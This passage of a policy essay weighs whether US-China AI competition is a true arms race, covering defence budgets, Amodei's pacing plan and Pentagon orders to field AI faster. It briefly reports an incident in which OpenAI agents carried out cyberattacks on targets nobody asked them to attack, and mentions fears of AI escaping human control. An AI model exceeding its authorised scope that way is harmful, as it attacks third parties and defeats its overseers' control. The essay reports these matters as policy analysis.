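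These cases show that a mistaken belief can drive a real build-up, but not that the word "race" was to blame. The Bulletin's article also concedes that the scientists of 1942 were right to press ahead, given how little they knew about the German programme. It supports better intelligence as the remedy, which would do more than a change of vocabulary. Intelligence may be especially hard to get right for AI because, as the engineer Missy Cummings has pointed out, a country can fake progress fairly easily and others may then spend heavily to match it.

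The effect of race talk on domestic regulation is easier to trace. Senator Ted Cruz said in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws used the same argument. The House passed the ban that month, but Congress did not enact it, so the appeal to China, though powerful, does not always succeed. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, has described how lobbyists use this appeal to make regulation look unpatriotic. Lobbyists relied more on economic arguments against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and found national security arguments especially useful in Washington.

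Race thinking has also led to new restrictions. Transformer connects it with the Biden administration's October 2022 controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford, so a person can take the dangers of AI seriously and still want to keep a rival behind.

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that the belief holds only if three things are true: the lead gained by deregulating must last, regulation must slow innovation substantially, and the extra speed must make the country safer on balance. He rejects all three. His evidence is strongest on the first point, that leads are brief. He has less evidence about how much regulation slows innovation because, as he notes, much of the research concerns environmental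 rules. One review of that research found generally small effects on competitiveness, but findings about carmakers and chemical plants may not apply to AI laboratories. He also argues that deregulation removes defences a country needs against cyberattacks and biological weapons, whether or not it is ahead.

### The fear of a Chinese lead

Amodei is an unusual advocate for taking the race seriously, because his essay is a plea to slow down. He was alarmed by the acceleration in AI and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that each leading company first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian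 ones.

Amodei's fear of China limits how far he would slow AI development. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) reports that he thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so a six-month lead over Chinese projects gives them about six months to give up. He sees "grave danger" in slowing down further. Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they got through safely, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-guided drones.

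This position is compatible with Scharre's, because Scharre never asked the United States to stop competing and Amodei's argument does not rely on military budgets. Scharre's main worry about the competition is that everyone will field unsafe systems, while Amodei also worries that an adversary will field a system that works well.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he thinks the danger has been asserted more than demonstrated. A country could lead in language models and trail in robotics or factories, and drones need minerals, engineers and supply chains as well as software. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control while assuming that China would be able to control it as a weapon. Amodei has a partial answer, since he treats loss of control and Chinese domination as alternative outcomes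 and fears both. It is harder to answer Bauschard's warning that a large American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act, and tempt it to move against Taiwan or American companies.

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, disputed the claim that China would win if America slowed down, arguing that people who make it misjudge what Beijing can do. Like Amodei, he disagrees with opponents of pacing, but his argument also weakens the fear that leads Amodei to limit how far America should slow. The comparison with the missile gap only partly fits. Americans in the 1950s were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union already had. Amodei accepts that China is behind and worries about what would happen if America slowed by more than its lead, so an accurate assessment of China's present strength would not be enough to settle the matter.

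Computing power may be a better guide. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He argued that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research because, as AI systems improve, the country with more computing power will be able to run more AI researchers and workers. On this view, the United States has room to slow down. He also considered how the argument might fail, for instance if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if export controls broke down.

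The same advantage makes an agreement harder to reach. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. The lead that makes Washington feel safe pausing is also why a pause feels like defeat in Beijing. This is the kind of security dilemma Scharre described, but over computing power instead of weapons.

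### When the competitors are companies

Scharre wrote about armed forces, and parts of his argument do not apply to companies that build advanced AI. Wallace's spending test cannot be used on them, because they have no military budgets. Scharre's argument about a race to the bottom on safety applies much better. Amodei uses the same phrase to describe what commercial incentives can do. Karpf (2026), a sharp critic of Amodei, agrees with him on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and thinks that a few lightly regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

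A government can impose the same tests on every AI company within its borders, so that none loses ground to the others by being careful, whereas nobody can impose Scharre's circuit breakers on both the United States and China. Amodei's plan depends on this power, since he says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Karpf asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, nevertheless responded favourably to the plan.

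Inspecting AI companies is also easier than inspecting militaries. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to accepting them without waiting for its competitors. It is hard to imagine the American and Chinese armed forces admitting each other's inspectors to their weapons laboratories. Scharre hoped only that the two militaries would reveal something about how they test.

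Competitors also don't always cut corners. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and released the model in stages until November. That decision counts against the prediction that no developer will ever choose to wait, but it doesn't prove that commercial pressure is harmless. Competition was much milder then, and the incident that alarmed Amodei involved the same company. A company may decide that a harmful product would hurt it more than a delay, much as Scharre thinks well-tested weapons will serve a military better in the long run.

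The argument about China affects whether governments will regulate AI companies. A legislature that believes any delay will let China win has a reason not to impose common rules, even when those rules would relieve its own companies of the pressure to rush. Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. American legislation could stop American companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it could not by itself bind their Chinese rivals.

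## The argument against military budgets and orders, 2025 to 2026

### The adoption competition

Scharre restated his argument in October 2025, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He said that the military contest over AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense, because AI takes up only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. "That's not even a priority," he added. Judging by their spending, he thinks senior officials' top priority is the F-35, though they may say it is AI.

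Scharre prefers to call the contest between the United States and China an adoption competition, because both militaries can get roughly the same AI technology and the advantage goes to the one that learns to use it better. He supposed that the leading American laboratories were six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, but said the American military was "charitably" five years behind the laboratories in its use of AI, and perhaps ten. He concluded that a one-year lead in models "means nothing".

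That is a little too strong. If both militaries were five years behind their own country's laboratories, the American military would still field systems a year more advanced. Scharre's point holds if the difference between the two delays is larger than the one-year lead between the laboratories. A military that cut its delay from five years to three would gain two years, twice what a one-year lead in its country's laboratories would give it. Scharre gave no figure for the Chinese delay and said it was not clear which side had the advantage.

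Scharre's best evidence that organisations matter more than technology comes from drones. The US Air Force and the US Army fly nearly the same aircraft, built by the same company. In the Air Force, pilots in flight suits fly them from a cockpit-like station on the ground. The Army uses enlisted operators, adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier, and has been more open to letting one person control several aircraft. Scharre attributes the difference to the Air Force's attachment to the identity of the pilot, which better software would not change.

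Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, partly agrees with this diagnosis. According to Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, he has stressed that the department has historically used AI too little.

### What a share of the budget can show

Scharre's 1 percent is an old estimate. He credited it to work Bloomberg had done "a couple years ago" and said the Pentagon had no good answer of its own. The estimate is also a share of the budget rather than a growth rate, but the two can be related with some arithmetic.

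AI's contribution to a budget's growth, in percentage points, is its share of the budget multiplied by its own growth rate. If AI accounts for $5 billion of a $700 billion budget, doubling AI spending in a year adds only 0.7 points. Raising total growth from a normal 4.5 percent to 10 percent would take another $38.5 billion of AI spending, an almost ninefold increase in a year. AI's small share of the budget therefore supports Scharre's conclusion, because it limits how much AI spending can raise the total.

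The limit doesn't last long if AI spending keeps doubling. After three doublings, the $5 billion spent on AI would be $40 billion, and the next doubling would add more than 5 percentage points to growth in the total military budget. An estimate several years old is a poor guide to spending that changes this fast. The total budget can also surge for reasons unrelated to AI, and such a surge might be an arms race, but not one in AI.

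### Military spending in 2025

Military spending in 2025, the most recent full year, shows no sign of a simultaneous surge. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, found that American spending fell by 7.5 percent in real terms, to $954 billion, while China's rose by 7.4 percent, to an estimated $336 billion. China's increase was its largest in a decade and well above Wallace's norm, but below his 10 percent threshold.

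US military spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new money for Ukraine through the Pentagon's budget that year, and SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. The United States kept investing heavily in its own forces, including $23.8 billion for two classes of submarine.

A longer period gives the same result. Between 2016 and 2025, Chinese military spending grew by 62 percent, or about 5.5 percent a year, and American spending grew by 11 percent, or about 1.2 percent a year. Multiplying the two annual rates, as Wallace did, gives a score of about 6, compared with about 20 for two states growing at the normal rate. China spent 1.7 percent of its economy on its military in 2025, the same as its average since 2016, so its military spending has grown with the economy.

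Military spending grew much faster elsewhere. In 2025 it rose by 24 percent in Germany, 23 percent in Poland and 14 percent in Taiwan. Taiwan's increase reflected tension with China, but Taiwan is far too small to count as China's equal in Wallace's sense. These figures contain no evidence that AI caused the increases.

### The 2027 request

In April 2026 the Trump administration requested about $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, the budget year beginning that October. This was 42 percent more than the year before. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for drones and other autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million the year before. That increase accounts for about 5 of the 42 percentage points of growth in the whole budget.

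Not all of this money was for AI. Nearly all of the group's $54.6 billion appears to be the $53.6 billion listed as "Drone Dominance" in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), Department of War being the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The document puts it in a section on new technology worth $102.5 billion:

| Purpose | $ billion |
|---|---|
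| Computing infrastructure for AI | 46.0 |
| Buying drones | 16.9 |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics for drones | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let drones work together | 4.5 |
| Drone operators, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Extra money for the Pentagon's priority AI projects | 0.5 |

More than half of the drone money would pay for logistics and defence against drones. The budget lines labelled as AI total $48.9 billion, about 3.4 percent of the department's $1.45 trillion request. Including the software for cooperating drones would raise that share to 3.7 percent. Bloomberg counted differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but AI at 3.4 percent is no longer the negligible item that Scharre described in 2025. If all $102.5 billion were new money spent in one year, it would by itself add about 9.7 points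 of growth, just short of Wallace's threshold. However, the department calls the drone programme a multi-year investment, so the effect on any one year would probably be smaller.

The request also shows how quickly the U.S. growth rate used in the test could change. Single-year increases of 42 percent for the United States and 7.4 percent for China, unadjusted for inflation, would give a score of about 310, three times that of two rivals whose budgets each grow by 10 percent. Wallace's smoothing would lower the score considerably, and China's own growth would still be below 10 percent, but the test would no longer clearly rule out an arms race.

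Congress has not granted the money. All $102.5 billion was in a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Republicans to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve a budget bill by simple majority. In June, *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins doubted it would pass. President Trump renewed his call for the package on 12 November, but *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) noted that some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget.

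A week later Senate appropriators released a draft of nearly $1.1 trillion. It moved almost $69 billion of the one-time money into the regular budget, mostly for needs such as munitions, missile defence and the F-35. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Even that $3 billion is thirteen times what the group had the year before, but adds only about 0.3 percentage points to the total budget's growth.

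On 21 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said, "We're out of time for reconciliation." He expected a final bill nearer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion, and thought it would almost certainly not pass until the next Congress. According to a Breaking Defense story carried on VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons* page, neither chamber had passed its own bill, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A total near $1.1 trillion would be perhaps 4 percent above the previous year's, which is ordinary growth, while a total of $1 trillion would be a cut.

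### Rivalry and other causes

Wallace also requires that rivalry, not domestic pressure, drive the growth. The Senate Appropriations Committee names China in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, but together with Russia, Iran and North Korea. The committee also says that American operations in 2026 had exposed how low the country's munitions stocks were, and that earlier defence budgets had failed to keep up with inflation. A separate request for $67.1 billion in defence funds for the war with Iran is also stalled in Congress.

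The $350 billion package had an even wider mixture of aims. Its largest section was $113 billion for the defence industry, including critical minerals and loans to companies. Another $36 billion was mainly for housing and facilities, with some for school vouchers. Fear of China explains part of the industrial money, since the Department of War wants to rely less on foreign minerals, but it does not explain repairs to barracks. The department attributes the drone programme to the lessons of recent wars, but says that staying ahead of adversaries is one aim of both the AI projects and the munitions purchases.

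Rivalry with China is therefore one cause among several. It probably contributes to the AI spending, but the $48.9 billion for AI depended on a bill that Congress looks unlikely to pass.

### The order to move faster

Scharre's warning that militaries in a race will test less does not depend on budgets. His 2021 examples did not show a foreign rival causing tests to be skipped, but an order by Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, provides some of the missing evidence. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three memoranda that the Pentagon issued together on 9 January 2026.

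The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". In it, Hegseth tells his commanders that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI usually means that a system pursues the aims its makers or users intended. Hegseth infers from the existence of a race that his forces should tolerate more risk from their own systems, which is very close to the reasoning Scharre warned about. The phrase "AI arms race" appears only once, in a technical passage about software with easily replaceable parts.

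The memorandum turns this attitude into rules. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a "primary procurement criterion". Seven priority projects, from drone swarms to AI agents that help plan and carry out attacks, must give their first demonstrations within six months. Officials must measure how quickly each project deploys and report on it monthly. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law.

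Hegseth lists testing, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring, among the areas from which he wants to remove "blockers". This could mean that testing delays new systems or that bureaucracy delays testing. The first reading is less comforting but more natural, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The board's power is also broad, because many of the Pentagon's safeguards are internal policies. One is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, whose first version Scharre's team wrote. According to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the White House has separately told the Pentagon to update that directive.

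Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That is mostly fair, though the memorandum also calls for measures of "mission impact" and criteria for "robust experimentation". Hegseth wants troops to try new tools in the field and report problems within days, which is a kind of testing. Finding faults this way may work well for office software but is dangerous with weapons.

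The memorandum also differs sharply from the previous administration's position. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also spoke of a technology race with China, but he argued that "ensuring security and trustworthiness will actually enable us to move faster", according to Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* (2024). How much a government will test evidently depends on who is in charge as well as on whether they believe in a race.

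Fear of a rival may not have produced the January strategy. The memorandum names no adversary and says the United States already has a lead. Officials may have talked of a race partly to move a slow bureaucracy, as Scharre had suspected earlier officials of doing. His warning would still apply, because testers who are told that speed wins face the same pressure whether or not Hegseth believes it.

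Scharre's idea of an adoption competition gives the strategy some support. If the American military is five to ten years behind and experimentation decides who wins, its leaders have good reason to hurry. He would probably object to the method more than the aim. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon had just launched to offer commercial AI models to its three million personnel. In the interview Scharre said that a company that buys AI subscriptions for all its staff hasn't yet changed how it works. If the 30-day rule succeeded, it would weaken his case that a lead in models hardly matters, because troops could then use a laboratory's new model while most of its six-month lead remained.

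### Testing and accidents

The January memorandum is an order to hurry, and that pressure might lead managers to drop tests, but it does not prove that anyone has fielded an unsafe system. The V-22 record was persuasive because auditors could list the planned tests, the tests that managers dropped and the warnings that crews lacked as a result.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. The office reports to the secretary and to Congress on whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. The main reasons Hegseth gave were saving money and ending duplicated work, not rivalry with China. But the strategy that followed calls for fielding more systems more quickly, and the cut leaves fewer independent people to check them.

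Automated tests could make up some of the loss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon continuously run standard tasks on its AI systems to measure how well and how reliably they perform. Such tests could be quick enough for a 30-day deadline. They are worse at predicting whether a system will fail when an enemy does something new, which is Scharre's main worry about systems developed in peacetime.

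Scharre cites accidents with automated weapons, in which the Patriot air-defence system was involved in attacks on friendly forces in 2003. These accidents show that such weapons can kill the wrong people, but they happened long before the current competition in AI, so they provide little evidence about whether that competition has made testing worse.

Scharre has even less evidence about China. In the interview he worried that the Chinese military might take more risks, either because it feels behind or because an order from Xi Jinping would override concerns about a drone's failure rate. He also said the Chinese officers he had met were sceptical of AI and wanted to keep people in control. Both are impressions, and the second counts against the common view in Washington that an authoritarian state will automate more readily. He described American test procedures as "pretty robust". Three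 months later the Pentagon received its own order from the top to put speed first, although its officials cannot waive tests that the law requires.

The January memorandum also calls for AI models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and for contracts that allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is over the same issue. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in October. The dispute is about who may set limits on military AI, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon has skipped tests. But it does make it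 harder for a supplier to insist on a contractual limit when it doubts its model is ready for a particular use.
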